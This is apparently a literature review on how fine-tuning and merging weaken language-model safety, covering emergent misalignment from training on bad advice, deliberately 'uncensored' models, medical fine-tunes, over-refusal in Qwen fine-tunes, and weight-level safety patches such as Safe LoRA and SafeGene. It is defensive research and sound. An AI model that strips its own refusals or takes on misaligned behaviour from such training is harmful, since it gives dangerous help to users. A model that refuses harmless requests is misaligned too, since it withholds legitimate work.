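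Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as medicine and finance, even models with only half a billion parameters. Springer and colleagues then trained two small open-weight models on bad medical and financial advice and gave them ordinary harmful requests. The answers were about as harmful as those of models trained on openly harmful data, so models don't always keep refusing harmful requests after this kind of training.

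These datasets were deliberately bad, and a medical fine-tune with a few accidental errors in its data is a much milder case. Still, an outside group that trains a model on poor advice could change the model's other behavior as well as the quality of its advice.

Researchers disagree about how easily this damage can be repaired. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) found only partial recovery in a model that also processes images. In one of its examples, the judge's misalignment score fell from 95 to 55 after training on harmless data, but the answer still contained stereotypes.

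### Can one unsafe ingredient spoil a merge?

Suppose two people fine-tune the same model W and produce W + D₁ and W + D₂. The simplest merge averages them:

W + ½D₁ + ½D₂

If D₁ weakened the model's refusals, half of that change remains in the merged model. The formula doesn't show whether that is enough to make the merged model comply.

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, tested several popular merging methods and found that they passed on unsafe behaviour along with useful skills. To address this, the researchers generated safety examples and used them, together with examples of the desired skills, to decide how much each model should contribute to the merge. Optimising a merge only for skills does not ensure that refusals are preserved.

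Merging in an unsafe model doesn't always make the result equally unsafe. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) merged fine-tuned models with their original models and recovered some of the lost safety while keeping the new skills. Lin and colleagues tested a merge of two uncensored models that fell between the two, but neither was safe, so the result can't show whether a safe model would offset an unsafe one.

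There is less evidence on merges than on fine-tuning, and a merge's effect on safety probably depends on the proportions and the method. If refusal depends on which of two competing signals is stronger, as Guo and colleagues found, a small change in the proportions could switch a merged model from refusing to complying. Safety tests of the original models therefore can't replace a test of the merged model.

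## Safety tests of fine-tunes that third parties have published

In the controlled experiments, researchers chose the training data, often a standard collection such as Alpaca. People who publish fine-tunes choose data for a purpose, may test the result and can discard a bad one, so their models could be safer or less safe than the experiments suggest. Researchers can check this directly by downloading published fine-tunes and giving them the same safety tests as the instruct models.

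### Popular fine-tunes in 2024

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, tested twelve community fine-tunes of small models from Google, Meta and Microsoft. For each of six instruct models, they picked two fine-tunes by sorting Hugging Face by monthly downloads and leaving out compressed copies. Each model continued 2,400 prompts, 1,000 of them severely toxic, and the researchers used a hate-speech classifier to count the toxic answers.

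Eight of the twelve fine-tunes were more toxic than their instruct model, and four were slightly less toxic. Most of the changes were small. Toxicity went from 4.1% to 5.5% in a Chinese-language version of Llama-3.1-8B and from 4.1% to 4.0% in a German one, and the researchers could not establish an overall difference for either. The largest increases were in two fine-tunes not advertised as uncensored, from 3.5% to 10.0% in one based on Microsoft's Phi-3 and from 1.1% to 6.7% in one based on Google's Gemma. In two uncensored fine-tunes, toxicity rose from 6.3% to 10.0% and from 0.6% to 0.8%.

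The researchers also fine-tuned all six instruct models themselves on Dolly, one of the datasets from the controlled experiments. This raised toxicity by an average of 3.6 points, compared with 1.6 points for the community fine-tunes. In four of the six families, both community models were less toxic than the Dolly version. Experiments with standard datasets may therefore overstate how much a typical published fine-tune raises toxicity, though twelve community models are too few to confirm this.

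Not all of the twelve models were popular. Together they had about 64,000 downloads in the month before the test, but the Chinese-language model accounted for 41,263 of them, and one of the others had only 16. The test measured hateful language in the first 50 tokens of an answer, so it wouldn't detect a model that politely gives dangerous instructions.

### How NICT chose and scored its models

*Safety Direction Adapter*, by two researchers at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), reports a much broader audit, carried out partly to find models to try their safety patch on. They drew on the same 2,688 small derivatives as the count of safety notes described earlier. Only 65 of those models' cards documented the task, training method and dataset as well as a safety-related intent or measure.

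The researchers hand-picked a varied set of models from the better-documented cards. They kept two families, with eight models to compare against Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and four to compare against Qwen3-1.7B. They added four derivatives each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B in the same way. The selection favours uploaders who write good documentation and deliberately includes some unsafe models, so its averages don't estimate how much safety a typical fine-tune on the hub has lost.

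The audit used 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts, grouped into four areas:

| Area | Benchmarks | Prompts | A higher score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Five sets of harmful requests, some of them disguised | 4,239 | The model complies less often |
| Cyber misuse | Five sets about hacking and risky code | 4,162 | The model complies less often |
| Over-refusal | Three sets of harmless requests that can sound dangerous | 2,137 | The model answers more often |
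| General ability | Samples of MMLU and BIG-bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems | 2,000 | The model gets more answers right |

The researchers used about 60% of the prompts to build their patch and scored the models on the rest. Scores run from 0 to 100. For safety and cyber misuse, the score is 100 minus the average attack success rate in per cent, with every benchmark in an area counted equally.

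Every model received the same system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. Here the instruction was to refuse unsafe requests. Using the same prompt makes the comparison fairer, but a fine-tune run without such an instruction might give less cautious answers.

### Llama fine-tunes that never had Meta's safety training

On average, the eight Llama models scored 4.9 points below the instruct model on safety, 4.8 below on cyber misuse and 9.5 below on general ability, but 2.6 points better on over-refusal. One of the eight is Meta's own pretrained Llama-3.2-1B, which has had no instruct training. The researchers included it to see whether their patch would help it. Without that model, the average losses are 3.1 points on safety, 0.6 on cyber misuse and 9.0 on general ability.

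The individual results vary far more than these averages suggest. This table gives the change from the instruct model, so a negative number is always worse:

| Model | Training data or purpose | Safety | Cyber misuse | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's pretrained Llama | No instruct training | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO (Llama) | Nvidia's Aegis content-safety dataset | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
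| code-instruct (Llama) | CodeAlpaca, a set of coding tasks | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| CyberXP (Llama) | A cybersecurity dataset | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct (Llama) | Instructions with step-by-step reasoning | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| Sushi-Coder (Qwen) | Competitive programming | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC (Qwen) | Calling software tools | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |
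| DynaGuard (Qwen) | Checking text against rules | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 | −13.6 |

The Aegis fine-tune scored 14.2 points lower on safety even though its maker trained it on safety data. The most likely explanation is that it started from Meta's pretrained model rather than the instruct version. The researchers compared one middle-layer matrix in each model with the same matrix in the instruct version. The difference was 18.3% for the Aegis model, the pretrained model and code-instruct, but only 0.9% to 3.8% for the other five fine-tunes.

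If that is right, neither model had any of Meta's refusal training to lose. Compared with the pretrained version, the Aegis model is about 3 points safer and code-instruct about 14 points safer. When all three models are excluded, the other five lost an average of 0.9 points on safety and improved by 5.6 points on cyber misuse. The Llama results are therefore weak evidence that third parties damage an instruct model's safety. Whatever its history, though, someone who downloaded the Aegis model for its safety note would still get a model much less safe than Meta's free instruct model.

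The Aegis model also seems to have trouble answering at all. When the researchers asked for Pikachu's birthday, it asked how many days remained until the next full moon. In the paper's examples, its answers to two harmful requests also read like new user requests. Its maker may have trained it to produce the dataset's prompts instead of good replies to them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that automated judges are unreliable on incoherent text, so some of this model's low score may not reflect a tendency to help with harmful requests.

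Vikhr-Instruct is the clearest case of a fine-tune that became safer. Its maker was trying to improve reasoning, and its model card has no safety note, but it complied with fewer harmful requests than before fine-tuning and refused harmless ones about as often. CyberXP complied with fewer requests for cyber misuse and answered more harmless prompts. A general increase in refusals therefore can't explain either model's improvement.

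Both models lost some general ability, as did every other Llama fine-tune in the audit. But this measure is weak for such small models. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct itself scored 16.9 out of 100, which is very low when half the score comes from a four-option exam.

### Qwen fine-tunes and over-refusal

The four Qwen3-1.7B fine-tunes were on average 0.7 points better than the instruct model on safety and 2.3 points worse on cyber misuse. Their main problem was over-refusal, as they answered 26.3% of the harmless requests, compared with 46.4% for the instruct model.

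Average safety changed little because Sushi-Coder's 13.5-point loss largely offset the tool-calling model's 18.5-point gain. The other three models, including Sushi-Coder, lost an average of 5.2 points. But the tool-calling model also refused far more harmless requests, including the one about Pikachu's birthday.

DynaGuard's score should be read differently because it is a guard model, which is not designed to be a good chatbot, and some of its "refusals" were verdicts on whether a message broke a rule. The fourth fine-tune was trained on a dataset labelled as harmful, but it lost only 2.7 points on safety, compared with 18.6 on over-refusal. Its sample answers include several clumsy refusals, so the dataset may have paired harmful requests with refusals and taught the model to refuse too much.

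### Larger models in the same audit

The results at 8 and 27 billion parameters are just as mixed. The four derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B were on average 1.4 points safer than the instruct model, but 8.4 points worse on cyber misuse. The four derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B lost 2.3 points on safety and hardly changed on cyber misuse. General ability fell by 13.4 points for the Llama derivatives and 8.5 points for the Qwen derivatives. The better safety average at 8 billion is largely due to Nvidia's Nemotron safety guard, which improved by 11.9 points but which few people would use as a general assistant.

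Coding models show the most consistent pattern. All four in the audit, one from each family, became less safe: Sushi-Coder lost 13.5 points, an 8B model trained on programming puzzles lost 13.3, a 27B model lost 4.1 and code-instruct lost 3.1. Four models are too few to establish a rule, particularly when one of them probably started from pretrained weights, but the results are still a good reason to test a coding fine-tune before letting the public use it.

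A quick inspection of the weights can't replace such a test. The researchers compared the internal signal for refusing in each fine-tune with the one in its instruct model, and found that the similarity between them was only weakly related to the losses. In Sushi-Coder the two signals were almost identical (a similarity of 0.97 out of 1), but its average loss over the four areas was 13.8 points, the largest among the small Qwen models.

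### Judges that disagree with each other

Three open-weight models (Qwen3.5-27B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-3-4b-it) judged the answers, and the majority verdict decided the label. All three gave the same verdict on only 22.4% of 275,966 answers, compared with the 25% expected from three coin tosses. The Qwen and Gemma judges agreed on 36.2% of answers, well below the 50% expected from two coin tosses, so they must often have favored opposite verdicts.

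The judges' instructions may be part of the problem. For eight of the 15 benchmarks, the judges saw only the answer, not the request, which makes it hard to tell a harmless explanation from a harmful one.

Some of the majority verdicts look wrong. The judges counted an answer from Vikhr-Instruct as compliance although it began "I'm sorry but I cannot assist on this topic", and did the same with an answer from the 27B coding model that opened with a string of punctuation marks. They also rated an 8B fine-tune 3.8 points safer than Meta's instruct model, which is hard to believe because the fine-tune's maker had removed its refusals.

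The researchers rescored the same answers with one judge at a time to see whether the measured benefit of their patch depended on the judge. On the Llama-3.2-1B models, the measured safety gain was 8.5 points by majority vote and 12.1 with the Qwen judge alone, while each of the other two judges alone showed a loss of 0.1. On the Qwen3-1.7B models, a gain of 3.5 points became a loss of 22.0 when Gemma was the only judge.

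These checks, including the 22.4% figure, used answers from patched models, so they don't show how far the losses from fine-tuning would change. But the same three judges also measured those losses. Differences of two or three points in the audit mean very little, and the researchers treat the exact sizes as a rough guide. They had no human labels to compare with. A fourth AI judge agreed with the majority on 79.2% of a sample from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, but on only 52.5% of a sample from a cyber benchmark.

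Judge models can differ widely in how often they agree with a person. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) compared five candidate judges with one person's labels for 300 answers, only some of which complied with an unsafe request. Llama 3.3 70B matched the person's labels 68.3% of the time, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b 94.3%, and GPT-5 99.7%. The NICT audit's Llama judge is much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B, although the judges in the two studies answered somewhat different questions.

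### Medical fine-tunes

The strongest evidence of accidental damage comes from medical models. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,100 high-risk questions about subjects such as poisoning, overdoses and drug interactions. Language models drafted the questions and people revised them. GPT-5 judged whether each answer contained unsafe medical content and whether it gave concrete instructions someone could follow.

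| Model | Unsafe answers | Answers with usable harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 61.2% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B | 22.6% | 19.1% |

The increase for UltraMedical is far too large for errors by the judge to explain. The model with 4.8% shows that medical training doesn't have to cause this much damage. The two Aloe models come from the same medical project but have different parent models. Meta's instruct model was much safer than Alibaba's, yet both Aloe versions ended up at about 23%. Aloe's own training seems to have determined the result, either because it overwrote Meta's and Alibaba's safety training or because the project started from pretrained models that never had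 it.

Being larger doesn't seem to protect a model from becoming less safe when it is fine-tuned. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests medical safety in three-turn Japanese conversations, and a higher score means a safer model. It compared two II-Medical fine-tunes with the Qwen3 models they came from. The score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 at 8 billion parameters and from 6.40 to 4.85 at 32 billion. Both fine-tunes belong to the same series, so these results are closer to one observation than two.

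A third test had less consistent results. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. They compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found no significant overall safety benefit from medical training. The Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe families were less safe than their counterparts, but UltraMedical was safer.

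UltraMedical can therefore look much less safe or safer than general-purpose models, depending on the test. Li and colleagues measured whether a model gives away dangerous knowledge, while the robot test measured whether it carries out a harmful order. The starting points also differed. The typical open-weight model in the robot study violated medical ethics on 72.8% of the instructions, so many of the general-purpose models could not become much less safe. Llama's instruct model had a nearly perfect record in the written test.

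All three studies tested medical models that were already well known to researchers. They don't show how the many obscure medical models on Hugging Face behave, and hobbyists may test their models less carefully than projects that publish papers. The studies also provide little evidence about fine-tunes for other subjects, where training data may contain far fewer dangerous details.

### Deliberate removal of refusals

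Unlike the makers of those medical models, the makers of uncensored models want fewer refusals. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested how well they succeed. The study searched Hugging Face for keywords that suggest weakened safeguards and found 8,608 repositories. It then selected 20 modified models and five unmodified ones, gave each 50 unsafe prompts, and used GPT-5 to classify the answers.

In the peer-reviewed version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the prompts on average and the modified ones with 80.0%. The September 2025 preprint gave 18.8% and 74.1%, which other writers may still quote. Lin and colleagues found a similar gap with more models and a cruder method. It is therefore fairly safe to say that most models advertised as uncensored comply much more often than unmodified ones, whatever the exact percentage.

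The selection procedure favoured the largest and most recent model in each family that could run on good consumer hardware. The results may therefore represent the best uncensored models better than the typical small upload. However, size didn't predict compliance within the sample, and one model with about 14 billion parameters ranked sixth. Only 3.2% of the modified models' answers were errors or nonsense, so the changes hadn't made them useless.

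Some prompts concerned crime and violence, while others concerned misinformation or content that only EU or Chinese rules restrict. The study counted partial answers as compliance. The unmodified models were especially likely to answer prompts about social stability in China, which raises their average compliance rate even though many users wouldn't consider those answers safety failures.

The comparison is also between two groups, not between each modified model and its own parent. One of the five "unmodified" models was DeepSeek's version of Alibaba's Qwen-14B, which DeepSeek had trained on answers from its larger R1 model. It complied with 39% of the prompts, while none of the other four exceeded about 18%. The baseline therefore includes a third-party fine-tune of Qwen that may have lost safety by accident. Without that model, the unmodified average would be about 14%.

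Deliberately removing a model's trained refusals had much smaller effects in the NICT audit. A version of Llama-3.2-1B modified in this way lost only 1.9 points on safety, and a similar version of Qwen3.5-27B lost 6.4. The common instruction to refuse unsafe requests may have restored some caution, and the unreliable judges may have hidden part of the change. Some of the removals may also have failed. In one of the paper's examples, the modified Llama model still refuses a harmful request.

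Accidental and deliberate changes can have similar results. UltraMedical's 61.2% is much closer to the 80.0% average for uncensored models than to the 1.6% of Meta's instruct model, though the two studies used different questions. People who download an uncensored model usually know that it will refuse less, but a clinic that downloads a medical model has no such warning and would have to run its own tests.

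## Safety patches tested on researchers' own fine-tunes

A clinic whose medical model answers too many dangerous questions could retrain it with safety examples mixed in. But the clinic may not have the original training data, and it would have to repeat the work after every update. Several research groups have developed safety patches that users can instead apply to a finished fine-tune. The groups tested the patches mainly on models they had fine-tuned themselves, so they knew how each model had become less safe.

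### Correcting an adapter by comparing two models

The simplest patches need no training at all. Many developers publish both a pretrained model and an instruct version of it, and Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, subtract one from the other in each layer:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

V holds everything that instruct training changed, including the safety training. A user's LoRA adapter adds its own change D to the same layer. Safe LoRA computes a corrected change:

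D' = CD, where C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. Multiplying D by C favours the parts of D along directions that instruct training changed a lot, and shrinks the rest. In each layer, the program then compares the directions of D and D'. It uses D' if their similarity is below a chosen threshold and keeps D otherwise. A higher threshold corrects more layers, which usually makes the model safer but removes more of what the adapter learned.

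Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 chat summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. This raised its attack success rate from 3.0% to 45.5%, and Safe LoRA lowered it to 8.8% by correcting about 11% of the adapter's layers. The summaries' score for word overlap with reference summaries fell only slightly, from 50.7% to 49.8%, compared with 34% before fine-tuning. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Safe LoRA had to correct about 35% of the layers and lowered the attack success rate from 20.6% to 10.3%.

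The paper's most striking result is less informative. Llama-2 complied with 95.8% of harmful requests after training on harmful examples alone, and Safe LoRA reduced this to 3.0%. But the researchers corrected every layer in that test, and the model ended up with the same attack success rate and almost the same chat quality as before fine-tuning. The correction may have shrunk the adapter until it did very little, in which case the user could have unloaded it instead.

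Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, use the same V but do without a threshold. They split an adapter's change into a part that fits the main directions of V on both the input and the output side, and three parts that fit on one side or neither. The first part stays as it is. They multiply each of the others by:

γ = 1 / (1 + E/E_ref)

E is the squared size of the part in question, and E_ref is the squared size of the well-fitting part plus 5% of the total squared size. Suppose the total is 1, with 0.4 from the well-fitting part and 0.6 from a single poorly fitting part. Then E_ref is 0.45 and γ is 0.43, so a little less than half of the poorly fitting part remains.

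Researchers tested the safety patch CSULoRA on a copy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that they had fine-tuned on 19,000 harmless examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. The fine-tuning raised the model's attack success rate from 2.7% to 60.6%, and CSULoRA reduced it to 1.7%. The patch also lowered the model's score for following detailed instructions from 83.0% to 79.2%, still above the 73.6% it scored before fine-tuning. On Gemma-3-4B-it, the patch cut attack success from 48.9% to 1.4% without lowering the instruction-following score. The researchers identified refusals with a list of phrases, so they may have counted some harmful answers that opened with a warning as refusals.

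### Safe LoRA in other groups' tests

Safe LoRA has done much worse in some later tests:

| Tested by | Model and training data | Harmful answers after fine-tuning | With Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, chat summaries and harmful examples | 45.5% | 8.8% |
| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B-it, instructions and unsafe examples | 48.9% | 4.0% |
| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the same data | 60.6% | 62.1% |

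Yi, Zheng and colleagues, in *NLSR*, tested it on a version of Llama-3-8B that they had trained on school maths problems, with 5% of them replaced by harmful examples. Harmful answers fell only from 53.2% to 45.0%, while maths accuracy dropped by almost half, from 51.0% to 27.2%.

The researchers who ran these retests were promoting rival methods, so they had little reason to look for Safe LoRA's best settings. Yi and colleagues used a threshold of 0.6, and Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used the released code's default of 0.5. The latter group did also try 0.35, the value that had worked for Llama-2, but it corrected very few layers and made almost no difference. A good threshold for one model evidently doesn't carry over to another, so users have to run safety tests to find one for their own model.

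A more basic objection is that V may not be a good guide to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues took the weight change from training on harmful data and kept only the part along the strongest alignment directions. The resulting model was more harmful than one that kept an equally large part along random directions. The same operation on a change learned from useful data made the model more useful. Correcting an adapter towards these directions could therefore preserve harmful behaviour along with whatever else the adapter learned.

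Yi and colleagues correct selected weights rather than whole layers. Their method exaggerates the difference between a weakly and a strongly aligned version of the model, uses the result to find the weights that matter most for safety, and copies those weights into the layers that fine-tuning has damaged most. On the maths fine-tune, harmful answers fell to 15.4% and accuracy rose to 55.6%. However, the method uses the separate LoRA adapters from the original safety training, which someone fine-tuning an ordinary instruct model from Meta or Alibaba wouldn't have.

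### SafeGene, a safety adapter for repeated use

All of these methods start from the adapter that needs repair. *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one safety adapter per model and adds it to every later fine-tune of that model.

The researchers first weaken a copy of the instruct model. They then attach a LoRA adapter to each layer of the copy and train the adapters on 3,000 safety examples, so that the copy again responds to harmful requests as the original does. Part of the training uses harmless requests, to keep the adapters from damaging ordinary answers. This produces a safety update S for each layer.

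Next they discard the less useful layers. For each one, they measure the average strength of the model's internal signals on harmful text, h, and on harmless text, b, and calculate a score:

c = max(0, h − kb)

The constant k sets how much activity on harmless text lowers a layer's score. The researchers keep the 70% of layers with the highest scores, because updating these layers should affect harmful requests more than harmless ones.

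For a new fine-tune with weights W, the patched weights in each remaining layer are:

W' = W + aS

The number a starts at 1, and S never changes. A short round of training adjusts a for each layer, using 64 harmful requests with safe answers and 64 examples from the fine-tune's own task. For Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, this tunes only about 22 numbers.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five instruct models on four tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic and judging whether a film review is positive. They measured attack success on three sets of harmful requests. Averaged over the tasks and request sets, the results were:

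| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With SafeGene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% | 32.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% | 35.8% |
| Average | 32.2% | 39.9% | 28.4% |

Fine-tuning raised the average by 7.7 points and SafeGene lowered it by 11.5, so the patched models were on average slightly safer than the original instruct models. Llama-3-8B improved by only 4.4 points. Fine-tuning had done little damage to that model, but this can't fully explain the small gain, because fine-tuning had damaged GLM-4-9B even less and SafeGene still improved it by 11.8 points.

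The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. The main judge, an older moderation model, rated nearly a third of the untouched Qwen2.5-7B's answers harmful. A newer Qwen model rated 80 of a sample of 2,400 answers from the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B harmful (3.3%), and SafeGene reduced that to 11 (0.5%). The patch lowered the harmful rate under both judges.

Average task accuracy barely changed, from 90.06% to 90.12%, but that average includes a 5.9-point gain in GLM's accuracy on news stories. The other 19 combinations of model and task lost 0.25 points on average. More importantly, accuracy at sorting news stories is weak evidence of whether a chatbot still writes well or has started to refuse harmless questions. Wang and colleagues recommend checking for over-refusal but report no test of it.

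Tuning the a values for each new fine-tune may be optional. On Qwen2.5-7B, leaving every a at 1 raised attack success by only about 1.4 points on one of the request sets and lowered task accuracy by less than a point. A user with no safety data could therefore probably get most of the benefit by loading the trained adapter without this tuning. Wang and colleagues don't mention a download, so someone would first have to train the adapter.

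### Fifty trained vectors in front of the prompt

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that adds to a model's input and leaves its weights unchanged. A language model turns each token of a prompt into a vector, or list of numbers, and the patch puts 50 more vectors in front of these. They work somewhat like a written instruction to be safe, except that training sets their numbers directly and they don't have to correspond to real words.

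For Llama-2-7B, the patch consists of 50 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or 204,800 numbers in total. That is 0.003% of the model's roughly 6.74 billion weights, as the paper reports.

Training a patch requires a safer reference model. This model can come from a different family or run on someone else's server, because training uses only its written answers. Training has two stages, and the target model's weights stay frozen in both. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the reference model answers a set of prompts, and training adjusts the 50 vectors to make the target model more likely to give the same answers.

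The second stage, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt: a safe one from the reference model and an unsafe one from the unpatched target. Training minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ(βr)

r = log(p₁(safe) / p₀(safe)) − log(p₁(unsafe) / p₀(unsafe))

Here p₀ and p₁ are the target model's probabilities without and with the patch, σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant set to 0.1. If the patch doubles the probability of the safe answer and halves that of the unsafe one, r is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. A larger r means a lower loss, so training raises the probability of the safe answer relative to the unsafe one. With only the first stage, the model wrote fluently but stayed nearly as toxic as before, while with only the second, toxicity fell but the text became much less fluent.

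In one test, pretrained models continued each of a set of prompts known to provoke toxic text 25 times. Adding a prefix reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 99.2% to 12.5% for Llama-2-7B and from 98.3% to 45.8% for Llama-3-8B. Llama-3's text also became harder for another language model to predict, a sign of lower fluency, although MMLU scores changed little. The result shows that a prefix can add safety to models without safety training, but the test did not examine whether it can restore safety lost in fine-tuning.

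A second test more closely resembled repairing a model. The researchers trained versions of Gemma, Mistral and Llama on harmless instructions, after which the models complied with 68% to 70% of 320 harmful requests. With the patch, none of the three models complied with any of the requests.

Arif and colleagues didn't test these patched models for over-refusal, though, and the models may refuse too much. Each patched model's fluency score matched its reference model's to four decimal places, which suggests that both were giving nearly the same stock refusals. A patch against gender bias had a similar problem. In the paper's examples, one prompt is about a friend who likes grey and another is about a friend who likes collecting things, but the patched model continued both with almost the same description of a sociable person who enjoys travelling.

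Patches for different problems don't combine well either. Averaging a toxicity patch and a bias patch brought the toxic rate back to 100%, and training a second patch to use alongside the first left it at 83%. The best combination was a single patch trained on both problems in turn, which gave a toxic rate of 58%, compared with 43% for the toxicity patch alone. In the main test, a toxicity patch on the same model, Llama-2-7B, gave a rate of 12.5%, so results may vary a good deal between training runs.

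The patch's main attraction for users is convenience. Its file is 4.71 MB, and it slows the model by only 2.5%. A LoRA adapter trained on the same data reduced toxicity slightly more, by 73% instead of 69%, but slowed the model by 24%, though merging the adapter into the model's weights would avoid that slowdown. The patch is a prefix made of vectors, so it needs software that accepts vectors as well as text, and it fits only the model it was trained for. The researchers published their code but don't mention finished patches.

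### Translating an unsafe adapter into a safer one

People who download an adapter from a hub usually have neither its training data nor a set of safety examples. For these users, *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeWTral, a neural network that takes an adapter's weights as input and outputs a safer version of them.

The researchers trained it on pairs of adapters. They collected about 80 datasets from eight fields, including medicine, law and chemistry. From each dataset they made one adapter, U, using only that data, and a second, S, using the same data plus safety examples. The translator T learns to turn the first into the second:

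T(U) ≈ S

It trained on eight pairs from each field, and the researchers kept two per field for testing.

NeWTral in fact contains two translators. A cautious one makes small changes and preserves the adapter's knowledge, but leaves more harmful behaviour. An aggressive one removes more of that behaviour, but it makes adapters from different fields almost identical and cost 23 points of accuracy on questions from those fields. A third network looks at simple statistics of each matrix, such as its average and size, and chooses a mixture:

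T(U) = (1 − g) × cautious(U) + g × aggressive(U)

For example, a matrix with g = 0.25 takes three quarters of its new values from the cautious translator. The values of g closely followed how much each matrix differed from its safe counterpart, which the network was never given.

On seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, NeWTral lowered the average attack success rate from about 70% to 13%. The rate was 1.4% for adapters trained with safety data. NeWTral lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on average, close to the 2.8 points for safety training. This accuracy loss is more useful than the paper's headline figure of 88% "knowledge fidelity", which measures how similar the answers are to the unpatched adapter's. The accuracy test had only 160 questions, so the losses for individual models, which ranged from zero to 8.8 points, are uncertain.

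NeWTral also worked on fields missing from its training. Leaving academic, biomedical or chemistry adapters out of training raised the rate of harmful answers by 0.7 to 6.7 percentage points, as measured by Llama Guard 3. Disguised requests were harder, with success rates of about 28% to 33%.

All these adapters ran on pretrained models, which haven't been trained to refuse. The starting rate of 70% therefore doesn't measure how much safety an adapter removes from an instruct model, and NeWTral's 13% may be no better than what an unmodified instruct model achieves. Each translator also fits only one base model, so repairing adapters for an instruct model would require making a new set of pairs on that model and training again.

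Arazzi and colleagues also retested CSULoRA, this time on adapters for an instruct model. It reduced average attack success from 54.1% to 43.6%, a much smaller drop than in CSULoRA's own tests. They argue that no single correction can work for every adapter. When they compared the differences S − U across eight fields, the average similarity was 0.03, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. An adapter and its own safe version had a similarity of 0.21.

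SafeGene's results count against the strongest form of this argument, because one fixed update made fine-tunes for four tasks safer. The two findings are compatible if many different weight changes can make a model refuse. Safety training could then change a medical adapter and a legal adapter in completely different ways, and a third change could still work for both. But SafeGene's four tasks were all simple classification, so it may work less well across fields as different as law and chemistry.

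### What each patch requires

| Patch | What its maker needs | What the user needs | Measured loss of ability | What the researchers released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | No training | Instruct weights, pretrained weights (or a weakened copy of the instruct model), a suitable threshold | Small in its own main tests, 24 points on maths in a retest | Code |
| CSULoRA | No training | Pretrained and instruct weights | 3.8 points on one model, none on another | Code |
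| SafeGene | An instruct model, a weakened copy, 3,000 safety examples | The adapter for that model, ideally 64 safety and 64 task examples | Almost none on simple tasks | No file mentioned |
| Prefix | A safer reference model and about 1,000 prompts | The prefix for that model, software that accepts vectors | Some fluency, little on MMLU | Code |
| NeWTral | Dozens of paired adapters for each base model | The translator for that base model | 3.7 points on average | Prompts, dataset lists and evaluation files |

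Safe LoRA and CSULoRA are the easiest to use today, since their code works directly on the user's own adapter. Both normally need the pretrained weights as well as the instruct model. If the developer hasn't published the pretrained weights, Safe LoRA can use a deliberately weakened copy of the instruct model instead, which gave Hsu and colleagues nearly the same results on Llama-2. The other three require someone to train and share a file. Arazzi and colleagues describe their translators as downloads that a publisher would distribute, but they don't mention a public copy.

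### What self-made fine-tunes cannot show

Researchers who make their own fine-tunes know the base model, the adapter's layout and the cause of the damage. An adapter from a hub may have a different rank, list the wrong base model or lack a record of its training. NeWTral handles only rank-32 adapters, so users have to convert adapters of other ranks first.

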